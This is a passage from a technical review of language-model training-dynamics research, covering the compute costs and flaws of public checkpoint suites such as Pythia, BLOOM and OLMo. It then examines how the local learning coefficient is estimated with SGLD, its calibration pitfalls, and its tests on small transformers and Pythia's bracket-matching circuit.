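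To test the third part of the hypothesis, Liu and colleagues extracted each task's function vector, the model's compact representation of the task. They then predicted the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error rose by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy, so combined tasks seem to have something in common beyond their components. The method cannot forecast a skill the model does not have yet, because it builds the vectors only from prompts the model answers correctly.

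Training these models again would have cost far more than the study. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report, a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 36,000 H100-hours to train on its first trillion tokens. Scaling that figure by model size gives about 217,000 H100-hours for all six OLMo and LLM360 models. The four Pythia models in the comparison took 96,200 A100-hours, or about 30,000 H100-hours. The total is close to 250,000 H100-hours, or $500,000, not counting failed runs.

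The task lists contain nearly 17,000 questions. If each question and its examples take 100 tokens, scoring 20 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 0.001% of the operations needed to train it on a trillion tokens. One H100 could do that in under half an hour if it ran as efficiently as in training, but generating answers is slower in practice, and finding the function vectors takes extra work. Downloading the 280 GB of checkpoints would take 37 minutes at one gigabit per second.

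### Other suites and their faults

A release with many checkpoints may still lack the ones a study needs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) used checkpoints from BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, and SmolLM3, a newer model with three pretraining stages. The table compares these with Pythia and OLMo. SmolLM3's first checkpoint comes about 95 billion tokens into training, assuming every step used the same number of tokens.

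| Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Checkpoints | First after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300 billion | 154 per model | step 1 |
| BLOOM | 560M to 7.1B | 350 billion | 8 per model | step 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 4 to 6.6 trillion (7B to 32B) | thousands in all | step 1,000 (7B) |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | about 6 trillion | probably 1,500 (7B) | step 1,000 (7B) |
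| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2 trillion | at least 29 | step 40,000 |

Holmström and colleagues found that ten of the 40 BLOOM checkpoints form five pairs of byte-identical files. For the smallest model, for example, the files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 are the same. The researchers could not tell which step each file came from, so they left out all ten. This removed four of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's eight checkpoints, including the two earliest.

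Duplicates like these can produce convincing false results. If two neighbouring checkpoints are identical, the model appears to have stopped changing. If an early file is actually a copy of a later one, a skill appears to form hundreds of thousands of steps too soon. Comparing the files' checksums before a study begins would catch both errors, and needs no GPU.

Removing the duplicates still leaves the checkpoints widely spaced. In the BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters, a measure of how far languages share representations rose from 0.13 at step 10,000 to 0.79 at step 100,000. Holmström and colleagues describe this as an abrupt transition, but there is no checkpoint between those two steps, and a steady rise would give the same two numbers.

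Some releases also arrive in parts. The K2-Horizon family, a successor to LLM360's models, comes from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). In MBZUAI's announcement, an IFM director said that all six models ship with their weights, code, training data and methodology, but the download pages show a less complete release. IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* lists intermediate checkpoints as released. For the 375-billion-parameter flagship model, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* offers only the final checkpoint, and IFM has promised to release the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code later. IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* contains a 32-billion-parameter model from the first stage of final training, and the finished model has yet to be released.

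### The runs behind the final run

All of these checkpoints come from the runs that produced the released models, and those runs used a small part of the compute for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues count 8.34 million GPU-hours in total. Development, which covers searches for good settings, tests of data mixtures and failed runs, took 6.85 million of those hours, or 82%. The total excludes 4.9 million hours used to generate synthetic data on different chips. Development took 68.5% of the hours in pretraining, 97.5% in mid-training and data mixing, and more than 91% in each stage of post-training. The later stages have short final runs, and Ai2 tried many versions of each.

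*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that total compute is typically 2.2 times that of the final run, with a range from 1.2 to 4. For Olmo 3, it was 5.6 times. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10 to 23% of research and development compute at three large AI companies.

They compare the 82% with about 50% for earlier OLMo models, but the two percentages have different bases. The 50% comes from *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), which found that development had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs, or about a third of the total. In GPU-hours, development took 680,000 of 1.65 million, or 41%. Development's share has therefore doubled from 41% to 82%, a larger increase than the comparison with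 50% suggests.

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) uses the 82% estimate to argue for openness, because other groups can build on shared exploratory work and avoid repeating expensive experiments. For research on training dynamics, the argument is strongest for runs that differ in one known respect, such as the data mixture or the learning rate. Developers make many such comparisons before settling on a recipe. At $2 per hour, Olmo 3's development hours were worth $13.7 million.

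Much of that work would be hard to reuse, though. Developers often change several settings at once, stop unpromising runs early and use only one seed. Many of the runs would also take little compute to repeat. Ai2's small-scale experiments for Olmo 3 went up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and a run of that size takes roughly 400 H100-hours. The large failed runs may be more useful to outsiders, since few groups would spend the compute to reproduce a failure. Ai2 has also released DataDecide, a suite of small models that it trained on different datasets for planned comparisons.

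## Estimating the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a small transformer

Most studies of stored checkpoints score something the researcher chose in advance, such as a skill or a type of attention head, so they can miss changes nobody thought to look for. Singular learning theory offers a more general measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how tightly the loss (the model's error on its training task) constrains the parameters near a given point. Some researchers estimate the LLC at many checkpoints and treat a change in the curve as a sign that something inside the network has changed. Each estimate takes thousands of extra gradient steps, so for a small model the measurements can use many times as much compute as the training run.

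### Counting nearby parameters with low loss

The theory defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, a point with no lower loss nearby. Take all the parameter settings around the minimum whose loss is at most ε higher, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks too, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that sets the rate:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant, and in some cases the exact formula has an extra logarithmic factor. A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly, because there are many ways to change the parameters with almost no effect on the loss. In the theory, such a minimum is called degenerate.

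With two parameters, the volume is an area. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the low-loss settings form a cross along the two axes. The area of the cross is roughly proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the disc's area shrinks 10,000-fold, but the cross's area shrinks only about tenfold. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses both examples to introduce the LLC as a measure of a network's complexity.

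The LLC does not depend on how steep the valley around the minimum is. The loss 100w₁² + w₂² rises much faster in one direction than w₁² + w₂², but the low-loss area is still proportional to ε, so λ is still 1. In a sum of separate terms like this, each squared parameter adds 1/2 to the LLC, each parameter raised to the fourth power adds 1/4, and a parameter that has no effect adds nothing. The LLC is therefore something like half the number of parameters that affect the loss. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of only about 1,000 for a handwritten-digit recognition network with 1.9 million parameters.

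Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect the LLC to change in stages. It describes Bayesian inference, in which each parameter setting has a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. With n data points, the most probable region is, approximately, the one around the minimum with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

When n is small, a simple solution with a low LLC can be more probable than a complex one, even if its loss is higher. As n grows, the loss matters more, and at some point a more accurate and more complex solution becomes more probable. If the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its LLC is 100 higher, the switch comes at about 117,000 data points. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, not by Bayesian inference, so the theory does not prove that their training follows the same pattern.

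### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The estimator that Lau and colleagues propose instead measures how much the loss rises when the parameters wander around near the checkpoint:

estimate = nβ × (average loss over sampled parameters − loss at the checkpoint)

The samples come from a distribution in which the probability of a parameter setting w is proportional to

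exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w\*‖²)

where w\* is the checkpoint and n is the number of training examples. β is the inverse temperature, and a higher value keeps the samples at lower loss. γ is the localisation strength, and a higher value keeps them closer to the checkpoint. Without it, the sampler could drift off and explore the surroundings of a different minimum.

The case of a single parameter shows why this gives the right exponent. Suppose the loss is aw² and γ is small enough to ignore. The samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβa), so their average loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for any value of a. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4, and both results match the volume definition.

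The usual way to draw the samples is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes noisy gradient steps. The sampler starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly changes the parameters by

Δw = (η/2) × [−nβ × gradient + γ × (w\* − w)] + noise

At each step, the sampler computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of training data. The minus sign means that the parameters move downhill, as in ordinary training, and nβ sets how strongly. The γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, more strongly the further away they are. The noise is a random number with variance η for each parameter, and it keeps the sampler from settling at the lowest point it can reach. The gradient and γ terms scale with the step size η, while the noise scales with its square root. The sampler also records the loss on each batch, and the estimate uses the average of these losses.

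Researchers usually run several series of steps, called chains, with different noise and average the results. Many discard the early part of each chain, called the burn-in, because the sampler has not yet spread out from its starting point. SGLD does not use Adam's running averages, so a checkpoint that holds only the parameters is enough.

The theoretically recommended value of β is 1/log n. For a run with 5 million training sequences, nβ would then be about 324,000, and the sampler would need tiny steps and very long chains. Researchers who work with transformers often choose a much lower β. The sampler can then move to points with higher loss, so the estimate describes a wider neighbourhood than the one in the definition.

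Nobody knows the true LLC of ordinary networks, so estimates can't be checked against it. Deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices, are an exception because mathematicians have worked out their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates agreed well with theory in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) also compared SGLD with an older method that computes gradients on the whole dataset at every step. The two methods gave nearly identical results in a small nonlinear network, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets.

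### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One is a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and about 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth checkpoint for most of the analysis.

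They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary where the slope was zero or close to it. The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic scale and the definition of "close". Once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement. This method gave five stages, and the team then searched for matching changes in the model.

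| Stage | Steps | What formed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predictions based on which token most often follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Use of a token's position; common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, and with them the ability to learn from context |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

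The boundaries between stages LM1 to LM4 are not clearly visible in the loss curve, unlike some boundaries in the second transformer. All four stages are over after about 1.7 billion tokens. Most Pythia checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so checkpoints saved only at that spacing would miss all four stages.

The stages match the structures less closely than the table suggests. The heads that later form the induction circuit begin to work together in LM2, before their attention patterns show it, and the previous-token heads continue to strengthen in LM4. The LLC falls during LM3, whereas the Bayesian account above describes moves to more complex solutions. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that an interaction between heads causes this fall, but they did not investigate it. They also trained a one-layer model, in which the estimated LLC drops between steps 400 and 900 for reasons they did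 not establish. This drop gives the one-layer model an extra stage boundary before step 900, when both models finish learning which token tends to follow which.

The second transformer has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression from examples. Each input is a list of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model predicts the next value. Its LLC curve also has five stages over 500,000 steps. During the first 1,000 steps, the model learns to predict roughly zero whatever the examples are, which is the best guess without using them. By step 40,000, it has learned to use the examples. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, the LLC falls and the model becomes less accurate on inputs that are much larger than usual. The researchers found no significant change in the last stage.

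The falling LLC has a plausible explanation in the regression model, where many weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, shrink to almost zero during these two stages. Other parameters that act only through those weights then stop affecting the output, so the loss constrains fewer parameters. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the argument strictly requires the weights to reach zero, and say they have not shown how much of the fall it explains.

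They also tested whether simpler measures would find the same boundaries in the regression model. Two common measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one of the four. This supports the claim that the LLC captures something that curvature misses, at least in this model.

When a researcher knows what to look for, a direct test takes far less compute than estimating the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues measured induction heads using only forward passes on 10,000 artificial sequences of 128 tokens, which takes about a thousandth of the compute of one LLC estimate for the same model. The LLC is more useful for finding when an unknown change might have happened, but someone still has to work out what changed.

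The team trained each model with five seeds to test whether the stages depend on chance. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split into further stages. The LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and the team drew no conclusions from these further stages. All five regression models went through the same five stages with very little variation. The comparison uses only the loss and LLC curves, so it shows that the stage boundaries recur, but not that the same structures form between them in every run.

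### What the curve cost

For each checkpoint of the two-layer language model, the team ran 20 chains of 200 steps with a batch of 100 sequences. Estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints took around 200 hours on one A100, whereas training the model took about six hours. Estimating the LLC for the one-layer model took around 125 A100-hours. The paper's text gives 20 chains for this model too, but its table of settings lists six chains.

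An SGLD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as a training step on the same batch. If the sequences have the same length, the cost of an LLC curve relative to the training run is therefore

(sequences per checkpoint × number of checkpoints) ÷ training sequences

The number of parameters cancels out, so compute can be compared by counting sequences. In the language model, each estimate used 20 × 200 × 100 = 400,000 sequences. One checkpoint every 100 steps gives 500 checkpoints, or 200 million sequences in total. Training used 50,000 × 100 = 5 million, so the curve should take 40 times as much compute as the training run, or 240 A100-hours. The reported figure of around 200 is reasonably close.

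For the extra seeds, the team ran fewer chains and reduced the compute to about 2 TPU v4 hours per run. Training each of these models took about 1.5 hours on the same kind of chip. Even a single chain at each of 500 checkpoints would process twice as many sequences as the training run, so the team must have run about one chain per checkpoint, or a few chains at fewer checkpoints. The first four boundaries still appeared, which suggests that locating large changes takes much less sampling than the original curve used.

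The ratio is even higher for the regression model. The team ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per batch at each of 190 checkpoints, which comes to 9.7 billion sequences, or 76 times as many as in training. The model is so small that this took at most 72 CPU-hours per run.

### The same settings on Pythia

The ratio is much lower for a model that trained for longer. A Pythia run uses 143,000 × 1,024, or about 146 million, sequences. An LLC curve with 400,000 sequences at each of 154 checkpoints would use 61.6 million, or about 42% as many. This figure is calculated from two sets of published settings, not measured, and it assumes that the sampler's sequences are as long as Pythia's. Hoogland and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens, half the length of Pythia's, which would reduce the share to about 21% of the run's tokens.

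At 42% of training compute, the curve would take about 215 A100-hours for the 70-million-parameter model, 30,000 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 57,000 for one model of each size. Measuring 20 well-chosen checkpoints instead of 154 would reduce the share to about 5.5%.

The calculation also assumes that 200-step chains are long enough for much larger models, which is doubtful. For deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues used chains of 10,000 steps at the smallest sizes and 50,000 steps from about 100,000 parameters upwards, with 500 examples per batch. At 50,000 steps per checkpoint and the same batch size, a curve over 154 Pythia checkpoints would take about 26 times as much compute as the training run. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) nevertheless applies singular learning theory to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

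### What other studies reported

A later regression study needed far less compute because its main result requires only one estimate per run. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained 24 models with 2.65 million parameters each. The number of hidden rules in the training data ranged from one to unlimited across the models. At intermediate numbers, the models first learned a general method that works for any rule, then dropped it and specialised in the rules they had seen.

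Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity. The specialised solution has a lower loss, but its LLC should rise with the number of rules it stores, so beyond some number of rules, models should learn the general solution first. The LLC estimates from the finished models fit this account. They rise with the number of rules and exceed the general solution's LLC at about the number where models begin to go through the temporary general phase. But above 32 rules, to the researchers' surprise, the estimates stop rising. The researchers suggest that these models may not have fully learned the specialised solution.

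Carroll and colleagues report that estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) took about one TPU-hour per training run, compared with three to four for training. Each estimate used eight chains of 4,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per batch. That is 21% as many sequences as in training, which would take 0.6 to 0.9 TPU-hours at the speed of training. The reported hour therefore seems to cover roughly one estimate per model. The paper also shows LLC curves over all of training, which would take much longer to estimate at these settings.

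The compute that Lau and colleagues list totals 469 GPU-hours. Of this, 287 GPU-hours were for 208 experiments with an image classifier, including both training and LLC estimation. Deep linear networks took 150, digit recognition 27 and a language model 5. The language-model figure covers ten seeds of the same two-layer design that Hoogland and colleagues used, with 30 A100-minutes per seed for training and one estimate. Hoogland and colleagues needed about six hours to train the model and about 24 minutes for each estimate, so the 30 minutes may leave out most of the training, or the two groups may have trained at very different speeds.

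The table compares the number of sequences or images in each study with the number used in training. The row for Lau and colleagues describes one of the runs in which they varied the image classifier's learning rate.

| Study | Per checkpoint | Checkpoints | In training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | 400,000 | 500 | 5 million | 40 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 51.2 million | 190 | 128 million | 76 |
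| Lau and colleagues, image classifier | 6.1 million | 30 | 15.4 million | 12 |
| Carroll and colleagues, finished model only | 32.8 million | 1 | 153.6 million | 0.21 |
| Pythia, with the language-model settings | 400,000 | 154 | 146.4 million | 0.42 |

### Calibration and diverging chains

These ratios leave out the compute spent searching for settings that work. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain ends before the sampler has explored the neighbourhood, and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too large, the estimate comes out too high, or the chain diverges and the parameters and loss grow until the computer can no longer represent them. If the localisation strength is too low, the sampler can escape to a region with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. If it is too high, the pull towards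 the checkpoint outweighs the gradient, so the estimate hardly depends on the shape of the loss.

Degeneracy makes divergence more likely. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain that the loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers. Far from the minimum, its gradient grows faster than the distance, so an overly long step can lead to an even longer one. The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient does not grow this fast. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on networks with known LLCs. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, much as Adam does. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that even a chain that does not diverge probably gives a biased estimate with a constant step size,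 and that the bias depends on the step size.

To find good settings, researchers run a sweep, estimating the LLC with many combinations of settings. Carroll and colleagues varied the step size and nβ on a selection of runs and checkpoints, looking for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays level. Some of the chains diverged during this sweep. Hoogland and colleagues found that a setting that works for the finished model can fail earlier in training, so a sweep has to include several checkpoints.

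Testing every combination of five values for each of three settings at four checkpoints takes 500 estimates, as many as the whole LLC curve of the small language model. Shorter chains take less compute, but they can hide slow drift. On the largest Pythia model, a single estimate with 400,000 sequences would take about 200 A100-hours, so a sweep of 100 estimates would take more than a quarter of the compute used to train the model.

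Lau and colleagues say that the search for settings did not add much to their total compute, possibly because most of their networks were small and each estimate took minutes. They stress that researchers have to tune the settings separately for each model size. Their own step size for deep linear networks fell by a factor of 25 between the smallest and largest sizes, and some runs still failed because chains diverged. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) adjusts the settings by hand even within one model, using a step size for the full model that is a fifth of the one for a single attention head.

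Tuning the settings separately for each checkpoint would make a curve hard to interpret, because a change in the estimate could come from the settings. Carroll and colleagues therefore chose one compromise configuration for all their models. They checked it on 25 checkpoints by comparing the average loss early and late in the chains after burn-in. The difference was below 1% for 16 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. A standard statistical test indicated that most chains were far from converged, but the researchers set it aside because it reacted to trends too small to matter in practice. The chains are probably stable enough for comparing models that differ by much more than 2%.

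### Checkpoints are not minima

The most basic objection to an LLC curve is that the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is not at one. The loss is still falling there, so the sampler can find lower loss by moving downhill. The formula still produces a number, but that number no longer has a theoretical interpretation.

Hoogland and colleagues accept that their checkpoints don't meet the definition, and they defend their estimates mainly with empirical evidence. Lau and colleagues had shown that the estimator recovers the correct value in deep linear networks that ordinary training had brought only close to a minimum. Estimates were also sensible throughout training in an earlier study of small autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input. In their own models, Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates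 at every stage when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. They suggest that the estimator might be measuring the LLC of a different function from the loss, one for which the current parameters are at a minimum or another point with zero slope. They leave whether that function exists, and what it is, to future work. Carroll and colleagues give the same defence more briefly.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows why stability is weak evidence. Suppose the loss near a checkpoint is a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature at all. The pull and the gradient then balance at a point downhill from the checkpoint, and the estimator gives

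−(nβ)² × ‖g‖² ÷ γ

The result is negative, although an LLC cannot be. Doubling the localisation strength γ halves its size. Strong localisation can therefore make estimates stable by keeping the sampler from moving far down the slope, whether or not those estimates reflect degeneracy. In a real network, the estimate combines the effects of the slope and the valley's shape. A bend in the curve could come from either, particularly early in training, when the loss is falling fastest.

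Cai proposes measuring how much the loss varies along the chain instead of how far its average lies above the loss at the checkpoint. This needs no reference loss, and a plain slope no longer makes the result negative. But the result still depends on the slope and on γ. The method also evaluates several batches at each recorded step to separate real variation in the loss from the noise of using small batches. In tests on small digit-recognition networks, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value at one point in training.

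The boundaries in Hoogland and colleagues' curves recur across seeds and roughly agree with independent measures of what the model had learned. This is better evidence for the curves than their stability is, and it suggests that the estimates track something real about training, even if it is not strictly the LLC. Repeating a curve with different localisation strengths would test this directly, by showing whether the boundaries stay in place. Cai did this for the variance method with five small networks at four strengths, and in 19 of the 20 combinations the curve fell early in training and rose late. For the two-layer language model, four full curves would take about 800 A100-hours, more than 130 times as long as the training run.

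## Measuring every component of a billion-parameter model at 154 checkpoints

LLC estimates for large language models are hard to check because nobody knows the true values, and the models' internal mechanisms are mostly unknown too. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compare the estimates with a mechanism they identified separately. They first intervened on parts of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to find the circuit it uses to match brackets. They then estimated the LLC of each part, which measures how tightly the model's predictions constrain it, at all 154 checkpoints. Finally, they tested whether these estimates and the intervention results change together during training.

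### The bracket circuit

The model reads a string of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), with up to four types of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting. Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict the one that matches the most recent bracket still open. A simple algorithm solves the task by adding each opening bracket to the top of a stack and removing it when its match arrives. The researchers therefore know exactly which intermediate values a network would need to track.

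The finished model ranks the correct closing bracket above all other tokens at 59.5% of the tested positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. That makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues set the output of each component to zero, combined the results with those of other interventions, and assigned 26 components to a five-stage circuit. When they removed the stack-encoding directions from the early components' outputs, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

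This is good evidence for the circuit in the finished model, but the circuit's components changed during training. On a simpler task with two bracket types, recovering 80% of the model's preference for the correct bracket took 24 components at step 1,000 and 13 at the end. The largest effect among three heads in layer 7 moved from one head to another twice.

### Local curvature in place of the loss

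For each component, Ji and colleagues change its parameters by some displacement u and measure how much the model's predictions differ from the checkpoint's original ones. Their measure, K(u), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Every checkpoint is therefore an exact minimum of K, even early in training, so the objection that checkpoints are not minima of the loss does not apply. However, K measures only how much the predictions change, not whether they are correct.

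Close to the checkpoint, K rises like a parabola in every direction:

K(u) ≈ ½ uᵀFu

The Fisher information matrix F gives the curvature in each direction, and the Fisher trace is the sum of these curvatures. For a random displacement of size r, the average of K is r² times half the Fisher trace. Here r is relative to the weights, so r = 0.1 moves each weight by about a tenth of the typical weight in its matrix.

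The curvatures also determine what an LLC estimate would give if the parabola were exact:

estimate = ½ × sum over directions of τr²μ ÷ (1 + τr²μ)

μ is the curvature in one direction, and τ plays the role of nβ in the sampler. A direction whose curvature is far above 1/(τr²) adds almost ½, and one far below it adds almost nothing. At low τ the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace. At high τ it counts the constrained directions, as an LLC should. In Pythia this count never levelled off. Between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, it roughly quadrupled with every tenfold increase, so the number of constrained directions depends on the chosen resolution.

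A single head has 2.1 million parameters, so its full matrix F would contain 4.4 trillion entries and take up 35 TB in 64-bit numbers. The team instead used gradient calculations to multiply F by selected vectors without storing the matrix. For each component at each checkpoint, 128 such products were enough to estimate the spread of curvatures.

The team also checked that its random displacements preserved the model's predictions. A draw counted only if it changed K by at most 0.02, the loss by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most two percentage points, and moved no weight matrix by more than half its typical weight. It also had to meet these limits at half and a quarter of the displacement. On a panel of 33 components, the circuit plus seven others, all 256 draws passed in 88.5% of component–checkpoint pairs at r = 0.1, but in only 18% at r = 0.4. At r = 0.1, the average of K typically differed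 from the parabola's prediction by less than 1%, so curvature explains almost all of K's average behavior in this region.

### Which measures follow a component's own role

The Fisher trace of every component fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late. Ji and colleagues compared it with the component's causal effect, measured as the KL divergence caused by setting the component's output to zero. They correlated the changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. The median correlation between the values themselves was only 0.15.

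Most of this association is not specific to individual components. The table shows how the median correlation changes when the researchers replace a component's own causal effect with the median effect across the model, or with the effect of a randomly chosen other component.

| Measure | Own effect | Model-wide median effect | Another component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
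| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The Fisher trace follows the model-wide trend almost as well as it follows the component's own effect, partly because it depends heavily on the rest of the network. The team combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints to measure how much each part of the network contributed to changes in the trace. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, later layers for 44% and earlier layers for 35%.

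The gain Fisher is the curvature of K when the component's whole output becomes slightly stronger or weaker. It is highly specific, but it is also close to the causal test, which reduces the same output to zero. Its near-perfect correlation with causal effect shows that the effect of a small reduction predicts the effect of complete removal. Once the researchers controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no association with causal effect (0.07).

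The count of constrained directions is the closest of the three to an LLC, but it barely correlates with causal effect for components inside the circuit, where the mechanism is best understood. The correlation is 0.09 for those components and 0.47 for components outside the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grow stronger along directions that the predictions already constrain, which raises the curvature but doesn't add to the count.

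Measuring components one at a time can also miss the importance of components that compensate for one another. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads in the first layer lowers the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80 out of 3.55 points on its internal scoring scale. Removing them one at a time lowers it by a total of 0.08. Changes in the heads' summed Fisher traces correlate with the summed individual effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03).

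The agreement also depends on the text and on how the researchers scale the parameters. At the final checkpoint, a carefully sampled LLC estimate ranks the 144 components much as removing them does, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation drops to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified the circuit. Using displacements of the same absolute size for every weight raises the two correlations to 0.86 and 0.56.

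### How far the usual sampler moves

Ji and colleagues also ran the usual SGLD estimator on every component, every layer and the whole model, at every checkpoint and for two versions of the task. This produced 49,588 estimates, all finite. But the sampler had moved so far from the checkpoints that the team does not treat the estimates as local measurements.

After s steps of size η, the sampler's noise has moved a parameter by about √(ηs). For a head, the sweep uses 160 steps of size 0.000025, so the noise moves a parameter by about 0.063. For the median component and checkpoint, the movement is 2.6 times the size of a typical weight.

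The team then tested several settings on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, with two chains each. The table shows the median displacement at the end of a chain, in multiples of the typical weight. The loss is for the whole model at the final checkpoint, where it starts at 1.38. The two middle rows use the localisation strength of a standard library for LLC estimation and the theoretically recommended inverse temperature.

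| Settings | Displacement | Chains that preserved predictions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Library, smaller steps | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Library, larger steps | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very strong localisation | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

A model that guessed uniformly among all tokens would have a loss of 10.83, so the sweep's settings destroyed almost everything the model had learned. With the library's smaller gradient steps, the sampler instead trained the model on the test strings. The loss fell below its starting value, and the estimates came out negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions. The test set had only 128 strings, which probably made the problem worse than it would be on a large body of text.

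Very strong localisation keeps the predictions intact, but the loss then has almost no influence on where the sampler goes. The draws form a random cloud around the checkpoint, which statisticians call the prior. The average of K over this cloud still gives the Fisher trace, and comparing clouds of different sizes gives the small part of K that the parabola misses. But an LLC estimate from these draws does not count the constrained directions, because counting them requires the loss to restrict the sampler more in some directions than in others.

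The far-ranging sweep's estimates correlate at 0.46 with how accurately a linear readout of the network's second-layer activity gives the distance to the last open bracket. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation is only 0.02, so the sweep seems to follow a slow trend and cannot show when the ability to track this distance formed.

### Compressibility as another check

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* by Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checks LLC estimates without a known circuit. If many nearby parameter settings give almost the same loss, it should be possible to store the parameters less precisely. For a model with d parameters and a tolerated loss increase of ε, the paper derives that the bits needed per parameter are approximately

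(λ ÷ d) × log₂(1/ε)

where λ is the LLC. The team rounded the parameters of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to a limited number of values. At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest number that kept the loss increase within 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more values, and over much of training the relationship was close to a straight line (R² of at least 0.98).

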